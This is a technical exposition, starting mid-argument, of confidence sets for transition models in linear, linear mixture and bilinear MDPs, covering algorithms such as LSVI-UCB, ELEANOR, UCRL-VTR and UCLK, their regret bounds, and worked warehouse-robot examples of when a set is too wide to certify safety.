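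4. With V held fixed, the row P̃(·|s,a) affects the objective only through q_h(s,a) Σ_{s'} P̃(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s'). Since q is never negative, the best row is the permitted one with the highest expected next value. The choice at one pair does not restrict the choice at any other.
5. This highest value is the expectation under P̂ plus a bonus b(s,a), the most that any permitted row can add to it. The dual problem then reduces to V_h(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a)], which one solves backwards from the last step.

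For a linear MDP, the optimisation has the additional constraint that the total features under the occupancy measure must match those of a reweighted version of the visited states. The dual variables for this constraint are regression weights. Solving for them gives the ridge regression of V_{h+1}(s') on the features, so the planner never has to write down the optimistic kernel.

The bonus b(s,a) cannot exceed ε(s,a), because V_{h+1} belongs to the class 𝒱. Using ε(s,a) as the bonus gives β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, which yields LSVI-UCB and its 2019 regret bound of √(d³H³T). This makes the algorithm somewhat more optimistic than it would be with the exact bonus from the set. Suppose V_{h+1} is never above 10, the regression predicts an expected next value of 9.8, and ε is 0.5. Every row in the set is a probability distribution, so no member can give an expectation above 10, and the exact bonus is at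 most 0.2. LSVI-UCB adds the full 0.5 and caps the values at H to keep them in range.

The same argument works for tabular problems, where the classic algorithm UCRL2 plans over the set of kernels within a given total variation distance of the observed frequencies. Duality turns this planning problem into dynamic programming with a bonus of at most the radius times the gap between the largest and smallest values of V_{h+1}. The set determines the bonus, so a larger radius leads to more exploration.

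### The global set and ELEANOR

The second set constrains all states together. In Neu and Pike-Burke's version of a linear MDP, each action a has its own measures, which form a matrix M_a with d rows and one column for each next state. The features φ(s) depend only on the state. The global set has one constraint for each action at each step:

max_{V∈𝒱} ‖(M̃_a − M̂_a)V‖_{Λ_a} ≤ ε_a.

The d-dimensional vector M̃_aV determines the expected next value in every state. For every V in the class, the constraint keeps this vector inside an ellipsoid around its ridge estimate.

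Sharing one matrix limits how optimistic a member can be. Suppose d = 2, Λ_a is 100 times the identity, and two states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both sets use radius 1, the local set allows a bonus of 0.1 in each state. In the global set, the two bonuses are the coordinates of one vector of length at most 0.1, so if they are equal, each is at most about 0.07.

Because the bonus in the global set is linear in φ, the value functions also simplify to min{max_a φ(s)·w_a, H}, without the matrix that contributed d² parameters to the cover for LSVI-UCB. The radius drops from order Hd to order H√d, and the regret bound becomes d√(H³T), a factor of √d smaller than LSVI-UCB's. Both bounds treat the number of actions as a constant. The detailed theorems in the appendix multiply each bound by |A|, because the learner must estimate separate measures for each action.

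The resulting algorithm is essentially ELEANOR, from *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020). Before each episode, ELEANOR solves one optimisation problem for the value weights at all steps, then takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. It also handles problems in which the values are only approximately linear. The paper leaves efficient computation to future work and notes that even checking one of the constraints can be computationally demanding because it involves every state-action pair.

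Only the vector (M̃_a − M̂_a)V_{h+1} affects the plan, so Neu and Pike-Burke search over vectors B_a with ‖B_a‖_{Λ_a} ≤ ε_a and use φ(s)·B_a as the bonus. Every model in the global set corresponds to such a vector, so the best choice of B_a is at least as optimistic as the best model in the set. This replaces a search over millions of matrix entries with a search over d numbers per action and step.

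But the search is still hard. For any fixed policy, the optimistic value is linear in B, so the value of the best policy is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex in B. Maximising a convex function over an ellipsoid is hard because there can be many separate local maxima on the boundary. Dynamic programming does not help, because it relies on choosing the bonus separately in each state. Here a vector that raises the bonus in one state may lower it in another, and the best compromise depends on which states the policy will visit. The same problem arises in linear bandits, which have no transitions.

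In 2020, no one knew whether an efficient algorithm could achieve regret of order dH√T. LSVI-UCB++ has since achieved this rate, so the better dependence on d no longer requires solving ELEANOR's optimisation problem.

### What membership guarantees

The local set is a confidence set over whole transition models. According to the appendix, every row of every model in the set must be a probability distribution. The centre P̂ usually fails this requirement and so lies outside the set.

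The global set has no such requirement. Neu and Pike-Burke let M̃_a be any real matrix that satisfies the distance constraint. The estimate M̂_a is at distance zero from itself, so it is always a member, even when the kernel it implies has negative entries or rows that do not sum to one. Some members are therefore pseudo-MDPs, decision processes whose transition kernels need not be made up of valid probability distributions.

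A set can meet the definition of a model-level confidence set without being informative. For example, the set of all possible kernels meets it because it contains the true one. For any two members of the local set, the expectations of any function in 𝒱 differ by at most 2ε(s,a), but this guarantee doesn't cover functions outside 𝒱.

To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose the warehouse is divided into ten regions of 100,000 cells each, and the features record only which region the robot is in. Every value function in 𝒱 is then constant within each region. If some action leads to region 2 with probability 0.3, with all its cells equally likely, a forbidden zone of 1,000 cells in that region has a true probability of 0.003. One member of the set gives the zone probability 0.3, and another gives it probability 0. Both give every function in 𝒱 the same expected value as the true kernel.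 Two members have a total variation distance of 1 if each puts all of a region's probability on a single cell and the two cells differ in every region.

More data will not shrink this disagreement, because the constraints do not distinguish between cells in the same region. The modeller can add the indicator functions of a few zones to 𝒱 without enlarging the radius much, but adding one for every possible zone brings back the total variation bound, with its √|S| radius.

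### Objectives that depend on visit frequencies

Some tasks need an objective other than the expected total of a fixed reward. A robot mapping the warehouse might maximise the entropy of its occupancy measure to spread its time evenly. Other tasks require it to match an expert's occupancy measure or to avoid spending too much time in any one state. With one state, two actions and one step, entropy is highest when the policy chooses each action with probability one half. No fixed reward makes this the only optimal policy, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that does not randomise.

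In November 2026, Lin and colleagues gave the first sample-complexity guarantee for such objectives in linear MDPs. Their objective is a sum of concave functions f_h(q_h), one per step. At each update, the gradient of f_h at the current occupancy measure serves as a pseudo-reward. For entropy with a smoothing constant τ, the pseudo-reward for a state-action pair is −1 − log(q_h(s,a) + τ). With τ = 0.01, the pseudo-reward is about 3.6 for a pair that the policy never visits and about −0.3 for one that it visits half the time. Because the pseudo-reward changes with the policy, the algorithm has to keep estimating how often the current policy visits each pair.

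In a linear MDP, the occupancy measure for h ≥ 2 has the form

q_h(s,a) = π_h(a|s) ω_{h−1}·μ(s),

where π_h(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and ω_{h−1} is the expected feature vector at the previous step. The algorithm needs estimates of μ(s) and ω_{h−1}.

The algorithm uses the ridge estimate μ̂(s) for μ(s) and stores it only for observed next states. Lin and colleagues call this sparse transition estimation. After 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, the algorithm stores at most 20,000 vectors, even if the warehouse has a billion cells.

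Estimating ω is harder because older policies collected most of the data, and averaging their features would describe those policies instead of the current one. Backward feature regression solves this problem. Let g_{h,t}(s) be the expected feature vector at step h if the system starts from s at step t and follows the current policy. For t = h this is just the average of φ(s,a) over the policy's actions, and for earlier steps

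g_{h,t}(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) g_{h,t+1}(s').

The inner sum is linear in φ(s,a), so the algorithm estimates it by regressing the vectors g_{h,t+1}(s') on the features of the stored transitions. It shortens any prediction that exceeds the maximum length of a feature vector, then moves back one step. At t = 1, it averages over the observed initial states to get ω_h. The algorithm can use old data because the next-state distribution for a given state and action does not depend on the policy that chose the action.

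Each coordinate of g_{h,t} is a value function for a reward equal to one feature at step h and zero at all other steps. So the method still relies on expectations of value functions, but it uses μ̂(s) to combine d of them into an estimated visit probability for any single state. LSVI-UCB does not estimate visit probabilities.

The algorithm clips each estimate of q_h(s,a) to between 0 and 1 and computes the pseudo-reward. It then evaluates the policy by regression with an exploration bonus, as LSVI-UCB does, and shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values.

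The covering argument needs two changes. The pseudo-reward depends on the estimated measures, and the number of non-zero vectors μ̂(s) grows with the data, so a cover of every possible estimate would grow too. Lin and colleagues instead cover the value functions obtained by using the true measures in the pseudo-reward. These measures are unknown but fixed, so they need no cover, and an extra term in the bonus accounts for the difference. The policy also depends on past data and becomes more complex with each update, so the algorithm projects each new policy onto a fixed class whose complexity is measured by a number d_Π. One such class contains policies whose log-probabilities are linear in given policy features, up to normalisation.

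After K episodes, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of its K policies at random for each new episode. Up to logarithmic factors, this mixture falls short of the best possible objective by at most order

H²[G√(d(d² + d_Π)) + Ld³√(d² + d_Π)]/√K + ε_proj.

Here G limits how fast the objective can change with the occupancy measure, and L limits how fast its gradient can change. The projection error ε_proj is the loss from restricting the policies to the fixed class. Apart from this error, the number of episodes needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to 1/ε², as with ordinary rewards. But the powers of d are high: with d = 10, H = 20, d_Π = 200 and L = 1, the term containing L alone requires about 5 × 10¹³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

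The projection error is small if the policy features can closely approximate the estimated values. But a smaller target error ε may require richer features, which increase d_Π, so the total number of episodes can grow faster than 1/ε².

The result also requires the objective's gradient to change smoothly and each component of the gradient to depend on only one state-action pair, which keeps errors at different states from adding up. Lin and colleagues also cover a looser condition, where each component may depend on up to D pairs and the bound has LD in place of L. An objective that limits how often the robot occupies each cell meets this looser condition with D = |A|. It penalises the squared excess over each limit, which discourages violations but does not guarantee that the final policy respects the limits.

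### A confidence ball for the whole matrix

The proof also gives a confidence set for the whole matrix of measures M. With high probability,

‖Λ^{1/2}(M̂ − M)‖_F ≤ √β,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In this bound β is of order d, whatever the number of states. It follows that the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true rows is at most √β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} at every state-action pair.

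This bound covers every row and every next state at once. It is consistent with the √|S| growth of the total variation radius because Euclidean distance is very small between distributions that spread their probability over many states. For example, a uniform row over a million cells has a Euclidean length of 0.001, so a row of zeros is within 0.001 of it. An estimate from 10,000 transitions out of one hidden mode would typically be off by about 0.01, ten times as far away as the row of zeros.

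By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the probability of a zone with m cells is at most √m times the Euclidean error. If the Euclidean error is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for a zone of 100 cells, even one chosen after seeing the data. For a zone of 10,000 cells, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. If the modeller had fixed the larger zone in advance, the same 10,000 transitions would typically be enough to estimate its probability to within 0.005.

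## Linear mixture MDPs: a set of weights that is a set of complete models

In a linear mixture MDP, the expectation of a function V at the next state is also the product of a known vector and an unknown one:

Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') = φ_V(s,a)·θ, where φ_V(s,a) = Σ_{s'} φ(s'|s,a)V(s').

Entry i of φ_V(s,a) is the expected value of V at the next state under base model i. The modeller knows the base models and can therefore compute this vector for any V before collecting data. In a mixture, a new V changes only this known vector and the unknown is always θ, whereas in a linear MDP each new V adds an unknown vector w_V. Information about θ gained through one function therefore applies to every other function and to the kernel itself.

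### Turning a transition into a regression example

For example, two simulators of the warehouse robot have slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and V is 10 in the next cell north and 4 in the current cell. For the action "north", the first simulator gives an average next value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 and the second gives 7, so φ_V = (9.4, 7). The regression example is this vector with target 10 if the robot moves north, or target 4 if it slips. If the true slip probability is 0.3, θ is (0.5, 0.5) and the targets average 8.2, which equals φ_V·θ.

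Each transition gives information about θ only in the direction of φ_V. If V were equal in the two cells, both simulators would predict the same value, so the transition could not distinguish them.

Value-targeted regression uses the learner's current estimate of the value function as V. Ayoub and colleagues favour this choice because predicting a single number is easier than modelling a whole next-state distribution, and because regret comes from errors in predicted values. The fit can also ignore parts of the dynamics that don't affect the task. They point out that the same way of training a model was adopted independently for MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games.

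One can also run a second regression on the same transitions with a different target function, such as the indicator of a forbidden zone, and keep only the weights that fit both. Each regression then gets half of the allowed error probability δ.

### UCRL-VTR

Ayoub and colleagues' algorithm is UCRL-VTR, short for upper-confidence reinforcement learning with value-targeted regression. It keeps a matrix Σ, which starts at λI, a vector b, which starts at zero, and a set C of candidate weights. In each episode k it goes through four steps:

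1. Find the θ in C whose best policy has the highest expected total reward, and compute the value functions V_{h,k} for that model by dynamic programming.
2. Play the episode, choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state.
3. For each transition, compute x = φ_V(s_h,a_h) and y = V(s_{h+1}) with V = V_{h+1,k}. Add xxᵀ to Σ and yx to b.
4. Set θ̂ = Σ⁻¹b and replace C with the new ellipsoid around θ̂.

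The ellipsoid is the one from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues:

C = {θ : ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ β}, with β = (H/2)√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Σ/λ^d)) + √λ·m,

where m is a known bound on the length of the true θ. The factor H/2 appears because the targets lie between 0 and H.

Ayoub and colleagues also define the set for general families of models, where there may be no weights to form an ellipsoid. A model stays in the set if its predictions for the past transitions are close to those of the best-fitting model, measured by the sum of squared differences. For a mixture, this sum is (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ − λI)(θ − θ̂), so the general rule also produces an ellipsoid, but without the small λI term in Σ.

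The value functions depend on the data, which caused the main difficulty in linear MDPs. UCRL-VTR avoids that difficulty by computing V_{h+1,k} from earlier episodes before it observes the transition, and never changing the target afterwards. The noise in y then has mean zero given the past, so the standard bound applies without a covering argument.

LSVI-UCB has to recompute all its regression targets in every episode, because an old target contains information about w_V for an old function V and the algorithm needs w_V for the current one. In a linear mixture MDP, old targets remain useful because they all depend on the same θ.

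This makes the radius smaller. With d = 10, H = 20, λ = 1 and 100,000 episodes, the term log(det Σ/λ^d) is at most about 205 if the base models are proper kernels. The bound on the corresponding term for LSVI-UCB, log N, was about 3,100. In general, β is of order H√d here and Hd for LSVI-UCB.

### UCLK and the set of valid weights

An ellipsoid of weights can include some that don't produce valid transition probabilities. With two base models, for example, it might contain θ = (0.7, 0.6), which gives next-state probabilities that sum to 1.3. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm UCLK (upper-confidence linear kernel reinforcement learning) removes such weights.

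UCLK is for discounted problems, which have no episodes. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so with rewards of at most 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The regression is the same as in UCRL-VTR, and the radius is

β = (1/(1 − γ))√(d log((λ(1 − γ)² + Td)/(δλ(1 − γ)²))) + √(λd).

The algorithm keeps its policy until the determinant of Σ has doubled, then recomputes the set and plans again. With d = 10, γ = 0.95, λ = 1 and two million steps, this happens at most about 456 times.

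The additional set is

B = {θ : φ(·|s,a)·θ is a probability distribution for every s and a}.

B is convex. If θ and θ' belong to B, the kernel for αθ + (1 − α)θ' is the row-by-row average of their kernels, with weights α and 1 − α. An average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so αθ + (1 − α)θ' belongs to B. Convexity matters in practice because C is convex too, and maximising an expectation φ_V·θ over a convex set is manageable.

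Checking the general definition can take a lot of computation, because it imposes one inequality for every combination of state, action and next state, or four trillion for the warehouse. For convex combinations of proper base models, Zhou and colleagues note that B is a simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights must sum to one because each base model's row sums to one, so the mixture's row sums to θ_1 + … + θ_d. Non-negative weights guarantee that every probability in the mixture is non-negative, so d inequalities and one equation are enough.

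Taken literally, the definition of B can admit weights outside the simplex. If two base models give an event probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the weights (1.2, −0.2) give it probability 0.08, which is valid in that row. B equals the simplex if each base model gives positive probability to some transition that has probability zero under all the others. The mixture then gives that transition a probability of θ_i times a positive number, so θ_i cannot be negative. Otherwise, restricting θ to the simplex is an extra assumption about the real process, though often a natural one.

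If the model is correct, intersecting C with B never removes the true weights. The true kernel consists of probability distributions, so the true θ is always in B. It is in C with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is in C ∩ B with at least that probability too. Zhou and colleagues prove this for all of UCLK's updates at once.

### From 100 trials to an unvisited state

The smallest useful example has two base models. For some state and action, an event has probability 0.2 under the first model and 0.8 under the second. If the second model has weight w and the first has weight 1 − w, the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6w. The event occurs in 50 of 100 independent trials of that state and action.

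Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency in n trials differs from the true probability by more than √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.136, so the 95% interval for the probability runs from 0.364 to 0.636. Solving for w gives

(0.364 − 0.2)/0.6 ≤ w ≤ (0.636 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.274 ≤ w ≤ 0.726.

Suppose the two models give some other event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 in a state that the system has never visited. The event's true probability is 0.1 + 0.2w, which must lie between 0.155 and 0.245 if the interval for w is correct. In that case, the intervals calculated this way for all events in all states are correct at once, so the 95% confidence applies to the whole kernel.

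The ellipsoid gives a wider range from the same data. With λ = 1 and m = 1, its radius is about 2.6, and the weights in C alone allow probabilities from 0.071 to 0.305 at the unvisited state. Intersecting C with the simplex restricts w to between 0.083 and 0.917 and narrows the range to 0.117 to 0.283. This is still about twice as wide as the Hoeffding interval, which assumes a fixed number of independent trials. The ellipsoid remains valid when the learner chooses each action based on earlier results and checks the set after every step.

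B helps most when the true weights are near its edge. If the event had occurred in 20 of the 100 trials, Hoeffding's interval would put w between −0.226 and 0.226. The simplex would remove the negative half, leaving the probability at the unvisited state between 0.1 and 0.145.

### Every member is a complete kernel

Each θ in C ∩ B defines every transition probability as Σ θ_iP_i(s'|s,a). These probabilities form a valid distribution in every row, including rows for states that never appeared in the data. C ∩ B is thus a confidence set over whole transition models, and it can be stored as d weights, a d × d matrix, a radius and the base models.

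Its members also agree with one another much more closely than those of the local set for linear MDPs. If the base models are proper kernels, the rows of two members θ and θ' differ by Σ(θ_i − θ'_i)P_i(·|s,a), so their total variation distance is at most

½(|θ_1 − θ'_1| + … + |θ_d − θ'_d|).

Ayoub and colleagues use this inequality to bound the complexity of the model class, omitting the factor of ½ because they sum absolute differences. The inequality contains no |S|. In the example, any two kernels with w between 0.274 and 0.726 are within 0.452 of each other in every row. If the event occurred in 5,000 of 10,000 trials, the bound would be 0.045. In the earlier linear MDP with ten hidden modes and a million cells, 10,000 transitions from each mode gave a total variation bound of 5.9.

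The 100 trials narrow the range of w this much because the two base models assign very different probabilities to the outcome of the repeated experiment. If those probabilities had been 0.47 and 0.53, the trials would not have excluded any w between 0 and 1.

Even then, if the weights are non-negative, the probability a member gives any event lies between the lowest and highest values the base models give it. For the forbidden zone of 1,000 cells inside a region of the warehouse, the local set for the linear MDP allowed every probability from 0 to 0.3. If ten simulators all give the zone a probability between 0.002 and 0.004, so does every mixture of them, even before the robot has moved.

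### What the base models have to get right

That last guarantee comes from the simulators, not data, so it is only as reliable as they are. If every base model assigns probability zero to some accident in a state the robot has not visited, every kernel in C ∩ B does too. More data from other states will shrink the set without correcting the mistake. The confidence statement assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the real process exactly.

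Data can sometimes show that the set of base models is wrong. If the event in the example occurred in 95 of 100 trials, its probability would have to be at least 0.814, which requires w to be at least 1.02. No weights in the simplex fit, so either a rare error has occurred or the real process is not a mixture of these two models. UCLK's planning routine tests for an empty intersection before it starts, but this test only detects errors that show up where the robot has been. Ayoub and colleagues say that a larger radius could extend their regret bounds to processes slightly outside the model class, but leave the details to future work.

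*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* calculates such an enlargement for a related problem, in which some of the data come from an older system with slightly different weights. If G is the sum of xxᵀ over the old data and Δ bounds the distance between the two weight vectors, the radius grows by

Δ·λ_max(G)/√λ_min(λI + G),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For G = 100I and λ = 1 this is about 10Δ. Dividing by √101 to get the effect on the weights gives roughly Δ, and the same holds for any larger multiple of I. However much old data there is, the set cannot become narrower than the possible difference between the systems. The paper's regret bound is still never worse than the bound for new data alone, up to logarithmic factors.

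### The sum over next states

Computing with the base models can also be slow, even when they are known, because each entry of φ_V(s,a) is a sum over all next states, or an integral if the state space is continuous. LSVI-UCB does not compute these sums or integrals.

In a warehouse with a million cells and ten base models, one vector φ_V(s,a) can require ten million terms. Planning for all four million state-action pairs over 20 steps would take 8 × 10¹⁴ terms per episode. The number is far smaller if each simulator moves the robot by at most a cell or two, because nearly all the terms are then zero. A simulator with many interacting parts, such as a large queueing network, may not have so many zero terms.

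The usual alternative is to run each base model many times from (s,a) and average V over the sampled next states. If V lies between 0 and 1, then 10,000 runs per model give a standard error of at most 0.005 for each average, but with ten base models, a single vector takes 100,000 runs.

Zhou and colleagues describe a special case in which the same samples can be used for every state and action. If φ_i(s'|s,a) = ψ_i(s')μ_i(s,a), then only the d sums Σ ψ_i(s')V(s') are needed, and these don't depend on s or a. When one can sample from the normalised ψ_i, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. But such a process is also a linear MDP with d features, with the known functions μ_i as the features and θ_iψ_i as the measures. The shortcut therefore doesn't apply to the warehouse robot's local motion, and that motion was the main reason to prefer a mixture.

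Lin and colleagues object to the requirement in general. Earlier algorithms for linear mixture and bilinear MDPs evaluate these sums with a routine that Lin and colleagues call an "impractical integral oracle". Their own algorithms avoid it for bilinear MDPs, but assume that the learner has the matrix Σ_s ψ(s)ψ(s)ᵀ. This matrix is also a sum over all states, but it doesn't depend on V, so it only has to be calculated once. For a mixture of arbitrary simulators, the learner still has to evaluate the sums over next states.

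### Variance weighting and the best regret bounds

UCRL-VTR gives every transition the same weight. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, instead use the same kind of variance weighting as LSVI-UCB++, in an algorithm called UCRL-VTR+. The mixture form makes the variance easy to estimate, because V² is just another function whose expectation is linear in θ:

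variance of V(s') = φ_{V²}(s,a)·θ − (φ_V(s,a)·θ)².

The algorithm estimates the first term with a second regression that has V² as its target. The confidence set is still an ellipsoid.

UCRL-VTR+ has regret of order dH√T when d is at least H and T is large enough (about 130 million steps for d = H = 20). This improves on UCRL-VTR by a factor of √H. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for problems where each step of the episode has its own weights, so the worst-case regret can be improved only by logarithmic factors. LSVI-UCB++ has the same regret formula, but d counts different things in the two models.

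*Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first bound that depends only logarithmically on H, for problems with the same weights at every step and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Its leading term is d^4.5√K for K episodes. The confidence set contains each θ whose errors are plausibly just noise when tested in every direction of a fine grid, so it is not an ellipsoid. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the method is impractical.

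*Improved Regret Analysis for Variance-Adaptive Linear Bandits and Horizon-Free Linear Mixture MDPs* (Kim, Yang and Jun, 2021) reduced the bound to d√K + d², but still gave no efficient algorithm. *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2022) achieved the same rate with weighted ellipsoids and proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

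The worst-case rate is therefore settled, but easier problems allow a smaller regret. In *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of d√Var + d², where Var replaces K and measures the total randomness in the rewards over all episodes. For a deterministic process, the regret is nearly constant in K. Their algorithm is efficient and does not need a separate estimate of the transition variances.

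Later work has mostly extended the method to harder objectives. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) lets the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes and compares the learner with a sequence of changing policies. It uses variance-weighted value-targeted regression to learn the transitions, and the regret from learning them is still of order d√(H³K), which equals dH√T. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) adds constraints that the policy must satisfy. Its bound on the error from a single transition is 2β‖φ_V(s,a)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, the full width of the ellipsoid in the direction φ_V.

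## When a mixture set is valid but too wide to be useful

A confidence set for mixture weights can contain the true weights and still allow almost any probability for the event a checker cares about. With value-targeted regression, the set shrinks only along differences between the base models that affect the learner's value functions.

### Differences that the values do not reveal

Suppose there are two base models. For some state and action, the first always leads to cell x and the second always leads to cell y. The reward function ranks the two cells equally, so V(x) = V(y) = 1, but a robot in y blocks a fire exit that it should keep clear. If the second model has weight w, the probability of reaching y is w.

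Every transition from this state-action pair produces the regression vector φ_V = (1, 1) and the target 1. With λ = 1, the matrix Σ after n transitions has rows (1 + n, n) and (n, 1 + n). The ellipsoid's half-width in the direction (1, 1) is β/√(1 + 2n), which shrinks as n grows, but this only narrows the range for the sum of the weights, which the learner already knew was one. In the direction (1, −1), which moves weight from one model to the other, the half-width stays β for every n.

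In fact, no value of w between 0 and 1 ever leaves the set. Both coordinates of the centre θ̂ are n/(2n + 1), and for both (1, 0) and (0, 1),

‖θ − θ̂‖²_Σ = ½ + 1/(2(2n + 1)) ≤ 1.

The radius β is at least 1 if the known bound on the length of θ is 1. The ellipsoid therefore contains both endpoints and every mixture of them. Even after a million transitions that all ended at y, the set would still allow the probability of reaching y to be anything from 0 to 1.

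The set is still valid, and the learner loses no reward from its width, because every model in it predicts the same value. For the same reason, optimism does not direct the learner toward data that would identify the correct model.

Because the weights are shared, data from elsewhere can help. If the two models also differ on wheel slip along a route where delays reduce reward, transitions on that route will narrow the range of w everywhere. A wide set of weights can also be harmless. If two simulators make the same predictions in every state the robot can reach, data cannot determine their separate weights, but this does not affect predictions about those states. Whether the set is narrow enough for a function u depends on β‖φ_u(s,a)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, which bounds the error in the expected next value of u.

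The problem is milder when the values differ slightly. If V(y) were 0.9 instead of 1, changing w from 0 to 1 would change the expected target by only 0.1. Each transition would then add 0.01 to the precision of the estimate of w, compared with 1 for a target that equals 1 at y and 0 at x. With the same noise bound, the learner would need about 100 times as many transitions to estimate w equally well.

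### RiverSwim and WideTree

Ayoub and colleagues measured how much of the dynamics UCRL-VTR learns in two small simulated environments. They gave every transition probability its own weight, so d = |S|²|A|. They compared UCRL-VTR with UC-MatrixRL, which is also optimistic but fits next states instead of values. They also tested EG-VTR and EG-Freq, which use the same two kinds of target but explore by taking a random action with probability ε. The results are averages over 10 runs for the optimistic algorithms and 30 for the others.

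Besides regret, they report a weighted model error,

E(P̂) = Σ_{s,a} Σ_{s'} (N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)) |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|,

where N counts observations. The weights are the observed transition frequencies, which avoids penalising an algorithm for discarding actions early. A checker would want a stricter measure, since an error about a next state that never appeared in the data counts for nothing here.

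The first environment, RiverSwim, is a chain of states with a small reward at the left end, where the agent starts, and a large reward at the right end. Swimming left always works. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is, sometimes moves it right and occasionally moves it left. The experiments used 3, 4 and 5 states, with episodes of 4|S| steps.

UCRL-VTR had lower regret than UC-MatrixRL, and 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the algorithms other than UCRL-VTR to learn a good policy. UCRL-VTR also ended with a small model error, but Ayoub and colleagues think this is "an accidental feature of this environment". EG-VTR, which uses the same kind of target but explores at random, learned a poor model.

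The model is good, probably because values in a chain differ from state to state and change with the number of steps left. With five states, each row of the kernel has four free probabilities, so four sufficiently different value functions can determine that row. A 20-step episode can supply many more.

Ayoub and colleagues designed the second environment, WideTree, to remove this advantage. An episode has two steps. The agent first chooses one of two middle states, then takes one of two actions that lead to a terminal state. The reward depends only on the first choice, and is 1 for one middle state and 0 for the other. They varied the number of terminal states and used ε = 0.1 for the randomly exploring algorithms.

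UCRL-VTR quickly learned the right first move and had low regret, but its model was as poor as EG-VTR's. UC-MatrixRL was slower to learn a good policy because it kept exploring. All terminal states reachable from a given middle state have the same value, like x and y in the two-cell example. If one of them were unsafe, UCRL-VTR could not learn which action leads there.

Ignoring this information is a strength of UCRL-VTR for regret. Ayoub and colleagues conjecture that predicting next observations well brings little or no benefit for worst-case regret. But a safety requirement that the reward does not reflect depends on the information that UCRL-VTR ignores.

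UCRL-Mixed combines the two kinds of target by computing an optimistic value from each confidence set and using the smaller one. Its results were very similar to UCRL-VTR's, so the extra target did little harm in the environments tested.

### Using the same transitions with another target

If the checker knows which event matters, the simplest remedy is to rerun the regression with that event as the target. In the two-cell example, let u equal 1 at y and 0 at x. The regression vector is then (0, 1), and the target is 1 whenever the robot reaches y.

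Suppose 30 of 100 transitions arrived at y. With λ = 1 and an allowed error probability of 0.025 (0.05 split equally between the two regressions), the radius is about 2.7. The new ellipsoid and the requirement that the weights sum to one put w between 0.04 and 0.57. With 3,000 arrivals at y in 10,000 transitions, the range would be 0.27 to 0.33. In both cases, the values alone left w anywhere between 0 and 1.

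This requires the learner to have kept the transitions themselves, since the old Σ and b do not record which cell the robot reached. The target must also be fixed before the data come in, or belong to a list of candidates that the radius accounts for. For requirements over several steps, the target cannot be fixed in advance, because the function u_{h−1} in the recursion for the failure probability depends on the unknown weights. But for a fixed policy and unsafe region, the d weights determine u_{h−1} completely, so a fine grid of weights gives a list of N functions with log N of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

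A new regression target cannot make up for missing data. If the base models differ only in a corridor that the learner avoided, every regression on the stored transitions will leave w undetermined. A checker also has no basis for choosing a target until it is clear which events will matter.

### Bilinear MDPs and MatrixRL

Regressing on the features of the next state avoids the need to choose a target for each event. This is possible in a bilinear MDP, where P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·Mψ(s'). The known maps φ and ψ have d₁ and d₂ entries, and M is an unknown d₁ × d₂ matrix. Grouping the terms of this product in two ways shows why a bilinear MDP is both a linear MDP and a linear mixture MDP:

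P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) [Σ_j M_ij ψ_j(s')] = Σ_{i,j} M_ij [φ_i(s,a)ψ_j(s')].

In the first form, the brackets contain the d₁ unknown measures of a linear MDP. In the second, as Zhou and colleagues point out, they contain d₁d₂ known base terms weighted by the entries of M. These terms need not themselves be valid transition kernels, so their weights need not sum to one.

Knowing ψ restricts each unknown measure to combinations of d₂ known functions. For example, the warehouse has ten hidden modes and a million cells, divided into ten regions of 100,000 cells. As a linear MDP, it has ten million unknown numbers. If the modeller knows that all cells within a region are equally likely, they can set ψ_j(s') to 1/100,000 for s' in region j and 0 elsewhere. Then M_ij is the probability that mode i leads to region j, and only 100 numbers are unknown.

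This also narrows the range of probabilities for the forbidden zone of 1,000 cells in region 2. The local set of a linear MDP allowed any probability from 0 to 0.3, but the zone's probability is now always 1% of the region's. This precision comes from the assumption about ψ. If the robot favours the cells near the walls, the estimate for the zone can be badly wrong even when the region probabilities are accurate.

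Like any linear MDP, a bilinear MDP still needs a great many features to describe a robot's precise movement between neighbouring cells.

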